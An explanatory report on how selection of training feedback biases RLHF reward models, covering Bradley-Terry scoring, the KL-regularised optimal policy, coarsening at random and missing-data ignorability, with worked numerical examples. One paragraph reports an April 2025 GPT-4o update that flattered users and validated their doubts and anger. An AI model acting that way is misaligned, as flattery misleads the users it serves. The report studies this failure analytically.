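# When the process that selects a model's training feedback biases what the model learns

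## Feedback, reward models and the selection step

Developers of AI chat systems train them partly on judgements of their answers. A user clicks a thumbs-up, a paid annotator prefers one draft to another, or a second AI model scores an answer, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more answers like those rated highly. The best-known family of such methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had applied to their language models by 2023.

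A training set never includes judgements of every answer, because most users rate nothing, annotators see only a sample, and engineers discard some of the judgements they collect. The selection mechanism is the process that decides which judgements or examples reach the training set. If it is more likely to include some judgements than others, a model trained on the included ones can learn patterns created by the selection as well as what the judgements were about. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.

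### From a judgement to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, so that its answers score higher.

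An annotator reads a prompt q and two answers to it, a₁ and a₂, and picks the answer they prefer. In some interfaces, annotators also rate the strength of the preference on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers have usually reduced this rating to a choice between the two answers before training. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

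To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second is

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r of the chosen answer − r of the rejected one). That average runs over the pairs in the dataset, so a pair that never got there has no say in it.

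A reward model can be trained on feedback about single answers, without paired comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart reactions to messages from Meta's assistant. They labelled a response 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, and trained a classifier to predict the label. They used its prediction as one of three rewards, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

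In the last step, the developer wants a policy that gets high reward but stays close to a reference model π₀, usually the language model from before this stage. The usual objective is therefore the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from π₀, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from that of π₀. If β is small, the policy can move far from π₀ to increase reward.

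This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives as follows. Flip the sign and divide by β, so that the task becomes a minimisation. The quantity to minimise is then the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π(a | q) − log π₀(a | q) − r(q, a)/β. The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of π₀(a | q) · exp(r(q, a)/β). Divide that product by its sum over all possible answers, Z(q), and it becomes a proper probability distribution. The whole expression is now a KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, plus a term the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

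π(a | q) = π₀(a | q) · exp(r(q, a)/β) / Z(q).

The optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). If the reward model overrates one answer relative to another by d, the error multiplies the policy's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by exp(d/β). With β = 0.5, an error of 1 multiplies these odds by about 7. Actual training moves the policy towards this optimum without fully reaching it. Methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. They aim at the same solution and inherit any distortions in the pairs.

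### What the learner sees

The rest of this report uses three symbols. The features x are everything the learner has about an item, either the prompt and the answer or the prompt and both answers of a pair. The latent judgement y is the verdict the relevant judge would give on that item if asked, with y = 1 for "good" (or "the first is better") and y = 0 otherwise. It is latent because it has a value whether or not anybody records it. The selection indicator s is 1 if the judgement reaches the training set and 0 otherwise. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) uses a similar variable to define the general problem, in which some pairs of features and label from the true distribution never reach the learning algorithm.

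*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) presents the standard model of RLHF, in which feedback is a function of the human, the example and some random noise. The model has no selection step s, so every sampled example gets feedback. The survey warns that this framework departs from reality in several ways.

A developer wants P(y | x), the probability of a good verdict on an item with features x. The training set can only supply P(y | x, s = 1), the same probability among items whose judgement got through. Bayes' rule connects the two:

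P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x) · P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x).

If the chance of getting through depends on x alone, the fraction on the right equals 1 and the two probabilities agree. A developer who caps the share of conversations from any one popular chatbot character selects in this harmless way, at least as regards P(y | x); the overall percentage of good answers can still shift, because the mix of items has changed. If the chance of getting through depends on y as well, the two probabilities come apart. (Statisticians have worked out formal conditions under which a learner may ignore selection, coarsening at random and ignorability.)

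### A thousand answers

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers of one kind, so that x does not vary. Of these, 800 are good, meaning that the user who received the answer would call it good if asked. Users rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones.

| | Answers | Chance of a rating | Ratings in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 1% | 8 positive |
| Bad | 200 | 10% | 20 negative |
| All | 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 |

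Of the 28 entries in the log, 8 are positive, or 29%, but the true figure is 80%. Reporting 29% as the system's quality is naive conditioning, which means updating on the content of a report as if one had observed it directly, without considering why it was reported.

User feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions, and dissatisfied users are over-represented in it, according to Morandi and Viswanathan's *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). The paper cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction.

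Collecting more ratings would not correct this error. If the system gave a million answers and users behaved as before, the log would hold about 8,000 positive and 20,000 negative ratings, which is still 29% positive. The margin of error would fall from about 17 percentage points either way to about half a point, so the analyst would be far more confident in a figure that is wrong by 51 points. Rating every answer in a random sample of 28 would typically give an estimate within 8 points of the truth.

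Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with figures from the national vaccination portal. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37 percentage points on average, while the smaller one, with 2,700, was off by 14. The smaller survey wasn't accurate either, but its designers had more control over who took part.

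The log also doesn't show whether selection has skewed the ratings. A poor system would produce the same eight positive and 20 negative ratings per thousand answers if 286 of those answers were good and users rated good and bad answers at the same 2.8% rate.

In the example, the true odds of a good answer are 800 to 200, or 4. A good answer is one tenth as likely as a bad one to be rated, so the odds in the log are 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 (8 to 20). *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024), a study of biased data about social groups, proves that selection of this kind always multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two keep rates. This selection ratio is the probability that an item with given features is kept if its label is positive, divided by the probability that it is kept if its label is negative.

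A selection ratio of 0.1 may have no effect on the trained model. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the odds in the feedback log, and every kind of answer has a ratio of 0.1, every reward drops by 2.3. The policy depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so it is the same as it would have been without the selection, even though the quality estimate is useless.

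Suppose the system can answer briefly or at length, both styles are good 80% of the time, and users prefer neither. Users rate good and bad brief answers at the rates in the table, but rate good and bad long answers equally often. In the log, 29% of the rated brief answers are then good, compared with 80% of the long ones. The gap in reward is log 4 − log 0.4, again 2.3, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of long answers by 10 with β = 1 and by 100 with β = 0.5. Selection harms training when it is stronger for some kinds of answer than for others.

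### Who does the selecting

Users select by deciding whether to click; Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a heart. Curators select after the data is collected. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and filtered their comparison pairs by criteria such as how much the two answers differed in length or number of emojis. Red-teamers, who search for inputs on which a model behaves badly, tend to submit the attacks that worked. Teachers already know the answer and choose examples to help the learner find it. The model in training also affects selection, because its own answers become the next candidates for judgement. Nie and colleagues favoured prompts on which the reward model's scores for those answers were low or varied widely. One pipeline can apply several of these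 steps in sequence, each to the data that remains after the previous one.

### Selection, noise and bad judgement

Every one of the 28 ratings in the example is correct, so an auditor who checked them one by one would find no mistake. With label noise, by contrast, the recorded label differs from the judge's real verdict. Suppose that all 1,000 users rate their answers but each has a 10% chance of hitting the wrong button. The log will contain 720 positive ratings from good answers and 20 from bad ones, so 74% of the ratings will be positive. That error is much smaller than the selection error, and several independent ratings of each answer would mostly remove it. Several ratings of the same 28 selected answers would leave the figure at 29%. Favier and colleagues also show the difference algebraically. Random changes to the label turn the true probability into a linear function of itself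 (here 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74), whereas selection acts on the odds.

Raters' errors of judgement are a different problem, because the verdict itself is a poor guide to quality. If annotators judge all 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good, and half of the 200 bad ones look good to them, they will approve 900. Adding more annotators who make the same errors will leave the approval rate at 90%. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people assessing model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with no time limit, a problem that having them assess every summary would not have fixed.

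In practice the three faults overlap, and fixing one can introduce another. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each comparison pair. On pairs with one randomly drawn label, training barely improved a reward model, which stayed at 59–60% accuracy. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to about 71%. Nie and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to noise in single labels, but requiring unanimity is also a selection rule, one that removes the pairs on which people disagree. Accuracy on the remaining pairs is weak evidence of how the reward model handles contested ones.

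The best-known failure of user feedback is just as hard to attribute to a single fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This may be an error of judgement, if users in general approve of flattery, or a selection effect, if flattered users are more likely to leave a rating. Collecting more ratings the same way cannot distinguish the two, but asking users to rate randomly chosen conversations could, if nearly everyone asked responded.

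## Coarsening at random: when a report can be treated as a plain fact

In the example of the thousand answers, selection determined which verdicts were logged. Selection can also determine which of several true things a judge mentions, and then even a true report can mislead a reader who takes it at face value.

### Three prisoners, three doors and a reviewer

Two old puzzles illustrate this. In one, the authorities will execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c, and a does not know which two. He asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. That leaves a and c as possible survivors, so a concludes that his chance of living has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. This is wrong, because the jailer could always have named either b or c, and a would have drawn the same conclusion from either name. If that reasoning were valid, he should have put his chance at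 1/2 before asking.

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another door with a goat behind it, in this case door 3. If the host flips a coin whenever both other doors hide goats, door 2 is now twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car, so the contestant should switch. Most people conclude that the two doors are equally likely. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, recommend asking instead how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. The host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but would have opened it only half the time if the car is behind door 1.

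Feedback can have the same structure. Suppose a chatbot's response is equally likely to be fine, false or rude, and is never both false and rude. A reviewer who knows which it is makes one true statement, either "not false" or "not rude". If the reviewer says "not false", naive conditioning rules out "false" and gives "fine" and "rude" a probability of 1/2 each.

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, trace such errors to conditioning in the wrong space. The naive space contains only the possible states of the world, here fine, false and rude. The sophisticated space contains every possible combination of a state and a report. Constructing it requires knowing the reviewer's protocol, meaning what the reviewer would say in each state. If the response is false or rude, the reviewer has to give the only reassurance that is true. If it is fine, both reassurances are true, and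 the reviewer says "not false" with probability q.

| Response | Report | Probability | With a coin flip (q = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | "Not false" | q/3 | 1/6 |
| Fine | "Not rude" | (1 − q)/3 | 1/6 |
| False | "Not rude" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rude | "Not false" | 1/3 | 1/3 |

After hearing "not false", one keeps the two rows with that report and rescales them:

P(fine | "not false") = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q).

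With a coin flip, the probability that the response is fine is 1/3, the same as before the reassurance. The naive answer of 1/2 is right only if q = 1, meaning the reviewer says "not false" whenever that is true. Fallis and Lewis describe a host like this, Lazy Monty, who avoids a door with a stiff latch whenever he can. If q = 0, the reviewer says "not false" only about rude responses, and the probability that the response is fine drops to 0. Like the selection ratio of the rating log, q multiplies the odds of "fine" against "rude".

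After "not rude", the probability of "fine" is (1 − q)/(2 − q). The two posteriors, weighted by how often the reviewer gives each reassurance, must average 1/3 for every value of q. Naive conditioning yields 1/2 after either reassurance. If 300 of 900 responses are fine, a naive reader would expect 450.

As with the brief and long answers, this error can bias training if it affects some kinds of answer more than others. If the reviewer comments on every answer in one style and on none in another, equally good style, a naive learner doubles the odds of "fine" only for the reviewed style, so training favours it.

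Always working in the sophisticated space would avoid these problems, but it is often impractical. Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that conditioning on an event is legitimate only under a protocol that singles it out as something one might learn. Many Bayesians reply that one should condition on everything, including the fact that one learned it. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, answers that this reply already presupposes a protocol, and that often nobody can write that protocol down. Grünwald and Halpern also consider the sophisticated space often impractical, because it can be enormous and its probabilities may be unknown. For free-text feedback, it would have to include everything a reviewer might have written about every possible response. Methods exist for updating under an unknown protocol, but they usually give ranges of probabilities. It is therefore useful to know when the naive space is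 good enough.

### The condition

In *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, Heitjan and Rubin (1991) studied observations that narrow down a value without determining it exactly, such as a rounded number, a missing entry, or a survival time known only to exceed five years. They called such data coarse and named the condition that matters here coarsening at random (CAR). They paired it with distinctness, the condition that the parameters of the selection mechanism carry no information about the parameters being learned. Distinctness matters for fitting a model, but CAR alone is enough for updating known probabilities on a single report.

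Write U for the set of states in which a report is true, and assume that the judge never makes a false report. CAR holds for U if the judge is equally likely to make the report in every state in U (states with probability zero do not count). Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*, proved a theorem, which Grünwald and Halpern restate, that makes this equivalent to two other conditions:

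- Naive conditioning gives the correct answer: P(w | U reported) = P(w | U true) for every state w in U.
- Given that U is true, whether the judge reports it is independent of which state in U is the actual one.

The link between CAR and naive conditioning takes only a few lines to prove. For a state w in U, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | U reported) = P(w) · P(U reported | w) / P(U reported),

while naive conditioning gives P(w) / P(U true). For a state with positive probability, these are equal exactly when

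P(U reported | w) = P(U reported) / P(U true).

The right-hand side does not depend on w. So if naive conditioning is correct for every state in U, the report has the same probability in all of them, which is CAR. Conversely, if this probability is a constant c throughout U, then P(U reported) = c · P(U true), because the judge never makes the report outside U. So c equals the right-hand side, and naive conditioning is correct.

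In the reviewer example, "not false" is true of fine responses and rude ones. The reviewer always says it about the rude ones, so CAR requires q = 1. "Not rude" is true of fine responses and false ones. The reviewer always says it about the false ones, so CAR also requires q = 0, and no reviewer can meet both requirements.

A reviewer with q = 1 satisfies CAR for "not false", so a reader who received only that report could condition on it naively and be right. A reader who did the same with "not rude" would give "fine" a probability of 1/2 when the correct probability is 0. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2005) distinguishes CAR for the one report that arrived from CAR for every report that could arrive. The first is enough for a Bayesian drawing a single conclusion, but the second is needed to justify naive conditioning as a general policy. A training pipeline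 processes all its reports by the same rule, so it needs CAR for every report.

Published definitions of CAR also differ in subtler ways that still cause problems. *On Causal Inference for the Survivor Function* (2025) addresses several inconsistencies in how CAR has been characterised in survival analysis, the statistics of times until death or failure.

### Which sets of reports allow it

Grünwald and Halpern show that CAR is guaranteed only when no two possible reports can be true together. Each state then has exactly one true report, and the judge must make it, so every report has probability 1 wherever it is true. For example, a reviewer might label every response either "fine" or "not fine". A reader can safely condition on "not fine", even though it leaves open whether the response is false or rude.

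Jaeger gives the example of a clinic that runs a second medical test only if the first comes out positive. Whether the second result is missing depends heavily on the patient's condition, but CAR still holds because the three possible records (negative with no second test, positive then negative, positive then positive) exclude one another. For the same reason, CAR holds for a reviewer who always checks for falsehood first and checks for rudeness only if the response is true.

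Sometimes a reader can repair overlapping reports by reinterpreting them. If the reviewer has q = 1 and the reader knows it, "not rude" can only mean "false". The reinterpreted reports no longer overlap, so conditioning on them is correct. A naive reader can't make this repair because they don't know the reviewer's habit.

If the judge makes each of two overlapping reports, U₁ and U₂, some of the time, and there is no translation, CAR can hold only when the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In the example, no response would ever be fine, or every response would be. To see why, suppose that sometimes both reports are true and sometimes only one is. Where only U₁ is true, the judge must report U₁ with probability 1. By CAR, it must also do so where both are true, so it never reports U₂ there. By CAR again, it never reports U₂ at all, which contradicts the assumption that it makes both reports.

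For longer lists of reports, Grünwald and Halpern give a test based on a table of 0s and 1s. Each row is a kind of state, each column is a possible report, and an entry is 1 if the report is true in that state. Under CAR each report has a single probability γ, the chance that the judge makes it in any state where it is true. Since the judge makes exactly one report, the γs of the true reports must add to 1 in every row. If no non-negative γs do this, CAR is impossible.

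| Response | "Not false" | "Not rude" | "False" | "Rude" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rude | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two columns describe the reassuring reviewer. They give the equations γ₁ + γ₂ = 1, γ₂ = 1 and γ₁ = 1, which have no solution. Letting the reviewer stay silent does not help. Silence is compatible with every state, so it adds a column of 1s with its own γ₀, and the equations become γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₀ = 1, γ₂ + γ₀ = 1 and γ₁ + γ₀ = 1. The only solution is γ₁ = γ₂ = 0 and γ₀ = 1, which means the reviewer never says anything.

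If the reviewer can also report bad news, all four columns are available and the equations have a solution for any t between 0 and 1. The reviewer picks a question without regard to the response and reports the true answer. With probability t the report is "false" or "not false", and with probability 1 − t it is "rude" or "not rude".

Jaeger found a quick way to spot failures of CAR. If all the reports that are true in one state are also true in another, and the second state has at least one more, CAR cannot hold for a judge who uses every report. The γs for the first state's reports already add up to 1, so the extra report's γ would have to be 0. CAR therefore fails for the reassuring reviewer, because the one true reassurance about a rude response is also true of a fine response, which has at least one other true reassurance.

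The quick check misses some cases. Another of Jaeger's examples has six possible reports and five kinds of state. Three reports are true in each of the first two states, and each of the six reports is true in exactly one of those states. Two reports are true in each of the other three states, and again each report is true in exactly one of them. Adding the equations for the first group makes the six γs sum to 2, but adding those for the second group makes them sum to 3, which is a contradiction. Jaeger proves that comparing collections of rows in this way, with repeats allowed, settles every case.

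The test requires only a list of the possible states and reports. The states' probabilities don't affect the result, as long as all are positive, because if some protocol satisfies CAR for one such set of probabilities, then some protocol does for any other. Passing the test shows only that a protocol satisfying CAR exists, and the judge may be following one that doesn't satisfy it.

Coarsening at random can be especially restrictive with three reports. Suppose the reviewer can say "not false", "not rude" or "not fine", so that exactly two of the reports are true of any response. Each pair of γs must then add up to 1, so all three must be 1/2. This means the reviewer must choose between the two true reports by a fair coin flip, whatever the response. "Not false" then raises the probability of "fine" to 1/2. The reassuring reviewer also flipped a fair coin for fine responses, but always said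 "not false" about rude ones instead of saying "not fine" half the time, so the same report left the probability at 1/3.

Jaeger's version of the three doors has the same structure. The host opens one of the two goat doors by coin flip before the contestant announces her choice, so he might have opened the one she had in mind. Given that he didn't, her door and the other closed door are equally likely to hide the car. Slides by Gill and Grünwald, *Algorithmic + Geometric characterization of CAR (Coarsening at Random)*, mention a forgetful quiz player. If the player picks a door at random and then forgets which one, she knows only which two doors are still closed. Whichever of those two doors hides the car, the probability that this pair stays closed is 1/2, so CAR holds for her too.

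### Processes that produce it

An analyst rarely knows the probabilities in a protocol, so it helps to recognise the kinds of process that produce CAR. Grünwald and Halpern describe one, which they call CARgen. It starts with several ways of dividing the possible states into non-overlapping groups, selects one of these divisions at random, independently of the actual state, and reports which group the state belongs to. They compare each division to a sensor because the experimenter can choose which sensor to read but cannot control the reading.

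The reviewer who picks a question at random and reports the answer, whatever it is, follows CARgen. So does Fallis and Lewis's Random Monty, a host who opens one of the other two doors at random and so might reveal the car. If he reveals a goat, the naive answer of 1/2 is correct.

With 900 responses, 300 of each kind, and each question equally likely, the random questioner says "not false" about 150 fine and 150 rude responses. The reassuring reviewer with the fair coin says it about 150 fine and 300 rude ones. The extra 150 are responses that the random questioner would have labelled "rude". Throwing away every "yes, it's false" or "yes, it's rude" and drawing a question again until the answer is good news turns the random questioner into the reassuring reviewer. Every remaining report is still true, but discarding answers because of their content introduces a bias.

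A protocol can discard some readings and still satisfy CAR. CARgen cannot produce the protocol with three reports and a fair coin, because no two of those reports divide up the possible states without overlapping. Grünwald and Halpern therefore extend it to CARgen*, which may reject a reading and start again, as long as the overall chance of rejection is the same in every state. Suppose that the reviewer chooses at random among "Is it false?", "Is it rude?" and "Is it fine?" and rejects every yes. Exactly one of the three questions gets a yes for any response, so the chance of rejection is always 1/3, and the result is the fair-coin protocol. The reassuring reviewer fails this condition, because asking only about falsehood and rudeness means rejecting half the answers about bad responses and none about fine ones. Grünwald and Halpern prove that CARgen* generates every protocol that satisfies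 CAR and no others.

Jaeger doubts that such a balancing condition would often hold in nature. He calls a process robust if it still satisfies CAR after the probabilities of its random choices change, as long as nothing possible becomes impossible and nothing impossible becomes possible. He calls it honest if, with the random choices held fixed, every state compatible with the report would have led to the same report. This is a stricter standard than never saying anything false. When the reassuring reviewer's coin favours "not rude", a fine response gets "not rude" and a rude one gets "not false". The report "not false" is true of the rude response, but it isn't honest in Jaeger's sense because it is also true of the fine response, which would have got a different report.

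He proves that robust processes and honest processes yield the same protocols, which are the ones CARgen can produce. Statisticians call these protocols coarsening completely at random. Despite the name, they include the clinic's second test, because its three records never overlap.

Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, object to this notion of robustness. They start from a list of reports, possibly with repeats, in which exactly k entries are true in every state. The judge picks one of the k true entries uniformly at random. This procedure always satisfies CAR, and choosing at random among several such lists can produce every protocol that does. The three reports above are a list with k = 2. The judge's choice must be uniform, but nothing else needs tuning, and Gill and Grünwald point out that coins and dice make uniform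 choices without being adjusted.

That point is fair for coins but weaker for people deciding what to mention. Its importance is also limited by how long a list some CAR protocols require. The list length k can reach at least 34 with nine possible states and 10,946 with 21, following the Fibonacci numbers. Gill and Grünwald think small values of k may sometimes describe a real process, but they agree with Jaeger that protocols which satisfy CAR without being of the CARgen type will be very rare in practice. It is therefore useful to check whether a feedback pipeline works something like CARgen, with something unrelated to the answer deciding what to ask and the reply reaching the data whatever it was.

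### Missing data, and what feedback resembles

Statisticians routinely assume CAR, so it may seem odd to say that it rarely holds. Gill and colleagues described it in 1997 as a popular assumption with abundant applications, though they added that its full implications had not been realised. If CAR fails in nearly every interesting case, a large part of applied statistics would seem to be unreliable.

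Grünwald and Halpern reply that missing-data and survival problems often have one of the special structures that permit CAR. In the simplest missing-data problem, the analyst sees either the exact value or nothing. Each row in the table of 0s and 1s has a 1 for its own exact value and a 1 for "nothing", so the equations always have a solution, in which the value is equally likely to go missing whatever it is. CAR for missing values is called missing at random (MAR).

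Their example is a drug trial that measures the change in blood pressure for every patient except those who drop out. CAR holds if the distribution of changes is the same among dropouts as among patients who stayed. It may not be the same, and they cite a real study in which physicians judged that the drug's effect on dropouts was very different. The popularity of CAR in these fields therefore shows that it is often possible and convenient, but it can still be false in a particular trial, and no one can tell from the incomplete data alone. The cases of the jailer and the reassuring reviewer are worse, because no choice of probabilities would make CAR true.

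If an annotator gives every answer in the dataset one verdict from a list of mutually exclusive options, CAR is guaranteed. If a developer sends a random sample of conversations to annotators and keeps every verdict, the process is a case of CARgen in which the choice for each conversation is between a complete verdict and none.

A user who may or may not click thumbs-up or thumbs-down resembles the patient who may drop out. CAR can hold here, but only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. It fails in the example of the thousand answers, where 99% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones went unrated. How much the failure matters depends on what one wants to know. Someone who already knows that 80% of answers are good should put the chance that a particular unrated answer is good at 81%. Treating silence as uninformative would leave that estimate at 80%, which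 is almost the same. But someone who has to estimate the overall share of good answers from the ratings, and treats silence as uninformative, would get 29% instead of 80%.

Annotators sometimes report a degree of confidence, such as "80% likely to be fine". The standard way to update on this, called Jeffrey conditioning, sets "fine" to 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 between "false" and "rude" in their previous proportions, so 0.1 each. Grünwald and Halpern show that this is correct only under a generalised form of CAR, which here requires the annotator to be as likely to give that report about a false response as about a rude one. If annotators notice rudeness more easily than falsehood, most of the remaining 0.2 should go to "false". When the reported probabilities concern overlapping claims ("90% sure it isn't false, 70% sure it isn't rude"), Jeffrey conditioning does not generally apply.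 The usual substitute takes the distributions that fit the reported numbers and picks the one closest to the old distribution. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, even with two such reports possible, this method cannot be correct for both except in special cases that reduce to Jeffrey conditioning.

The judges most like the jailer are those who look at an answer first and then decide what to mention. A reviewer who writes one comment per answer, about whichever strength or flaw stands out, chooses among overlapping true statements for reasons that depend on the answer. If the comments are always positive, Jaeger's quick check will often rule out CAR without any data.

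The same can happen with comparisons. Suppose an annotator ranks three answers, A, B and C, all six orders are equally likely beforehand, and the developer keeps one pair from each ranking. If the developer draws the pair at random and records the winner, CAR holds. A learner that reads "A beats C" can then rightly treat the orders ABC, ACB and BAC as equally likely, and put the chance that B also beats C at 2/3. If the developer instead always keeps the best and worst answers, the same record is still true, but only the order ABC can produce it, so B certainly beats C and 2/3 is wrong.

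## Ignorability: when a model can be fitted without modelling the selection

A reader has to know how common fine, false and rude responses are before updating on a single reassurance. A developer who trains a reward model has to estimate quantities like these from thousands of judgements. The standard training objective leaves out the probability that these judgements, rather than others, reached the dataset. Selection is ignorable when leaving out this probability doesn't change the conclusions about the target.

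### Rubin's two conditions

Let θ be the parameters of the judgements, such as the share of good answers or the weights of a reward model. Let φ be the parameters of the selection mechanism, such as how often satisfied users click. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which we can draw likelihood-based or Bayesian conclusions about θ without modelling the selection.

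The first condition is that the missing judgements are missing at random (MAR). Given everything the analyst has observed, the actual pattern of recorded and missing judgements must be equally probable whatever the missing ones would have been. The second condition is distinctness. For likelihood methods, this means that every possible φ can occur with every possible θ. For Bayesian methods, it means that φ and θ are independent in the prior.

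Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, present the proof as a factorisation. The analyst sees some verdicts and the pattern s of which verdicts are there. The probability of seeing this is a sum over every value that the missing verdicts might have had:

L(θ, φ) = Σ P(recorded, missing | θ) · P(s | recorded, missing, φ).

Under MAR, the last factor is the same in every term of the sum. Call it c(φ) and move it outside:

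L(θ, φ) = c(φ) · Σ P(recorded, missing | θ).

Summing over all possible values of the missing verdicts leaves the probability of the recorded ones:

L(θ, φ) = c(φ) · P(recorded | θ).

Distinctness means that any φ can go with any θ, so the largest available c(φ) is the same for every θ, and only P(recorded | θ) affects which θ fits best. This is the likelihood an analyst would use if they ignored selection. A Bayesian multiplies the full likelihood by a prior p(θ) · p(φ) and integrates out φ, which leaves p(θ) · P(recorded | θ), up to a constant.

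For a reward model, the features x are given and only the verdict y is uncertain. An unrated pair contributes a factor of P(y = 1 | x) + P(y = 0 | x) = 1 to the likelihood, so it drops out. If selection is ignorable, training on the rated pairs alone is correct, and the missing pairs only make the estimates less precise.

If MAR holds without distinctness, ignoring selection tends to waste information rather than bias the estimate. Suppose a manager knows from a private audit that a share θ of answers is good, and sends each of 1,000 answers to review with probability 1 − θ, without looking at it. The reviewers receive 200. Their verdicts give an unbiased estimate of θ with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. But someone who knows the manager's rule can estimate θ at about 80% from the number of answers sent alone, with a standard error of only 1.3 points. Distinctness fails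 mainly when teachers choose examples because they know the target, a case covered in a later section.

### Three ways for feedback to go missing

If a developer picks 2% of conversations at random and annotators judge all of those, the verdicts on the rest are missing completely at random (MCAR), meaning that whether a verdict is missing does not depend on any of the data.

Missing at random (MAR) allows selection to depend on observed data. For example, cheap annotators could rate 1,000 answers, and the developer could then send experts 5% of the answers the annotators liked and 50% of those they disliked.

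| First verdict | Answers | Experts would approve | Sent to experts | Experts approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 800 | 720 | 40 | 36 |
| Disliked | 200 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 140 | 66 |

Given the first verdict, the chance that an answer goes to the experts doesn't depend on what they would think of it, so their missing verdicts are MAR. This doesn't make the recorded verdicts representative, since experts approve only 47% of the answers they see but would approve 78% of all answers. However, a model that uses everything on record will get the right result under MAR. Here it would estimate approval separately for liked and disliked answers, at 90% and 30%, and combine them as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

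If the developer deletes the first verdicts, the experts' missing verdicts become missing not at random (MNAR), although nobody has changed how answers reach the experts. Answers they would approve had an 8% chance of reaching them, against 34% for the rest, and nothing left in the data explains the difference. So a developer who wants to rely on MAR has to record whatever drove the selection. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that analysts of preference datasets typically have prompts, responses, a preference label and often a timestamp, but that rater identities are less reliably available and detailed logs of which task went to whom are often missing.

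In the rating log from the thousand answers, verdicts are missing not at random (MNAR). Lu and Copas (2004), in *Missing at Random, Likelihood Ignorability and Model Completeness*, note that with a single variable and no covariates, missing at random (MAR) and missing completely at random (MCAR) are the same condition. So if an analyst has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on one kind of answer, the verdicts are MNAR unless whether users rate an answer is unrelated to their verdict on it.

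MAR is sufficient for ignorability, but some models don't need it. In one of Lu and Copas's examples, a first measurement has mean θ, and a second equals half of the first plus noise unrelated to θ, much as if a second reviewer copied the first one's score at half strength. Once the first measurement is known, the second adds no information about θ, so a developer could lose it for any reason, even for being too high, without biasing the estimate of θ. Lu and Copas prove that such exceptions can't occur if the model is complete, which means that the only function of the data that averages zero under every θ is one that is always zero. A single yes-or-no verdict with an unknown probability θ is complete, because aθ + b(1 − θ) can be zero for every θ only if a and b are both zero. The exception therefore doesn't apply to the rating log.

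### One dataset or many

A likelihood or a Bayesian posterior depends only on the observed data, so MAR has to hold only for the missingness pattern that occurred. Bias, standard errors and confidence intervals describe how a procedure would perform over many hypothetical datasets, so they require MAR to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Seaman and colleagues call the first condition realised MAR and the second everywhere MAR.

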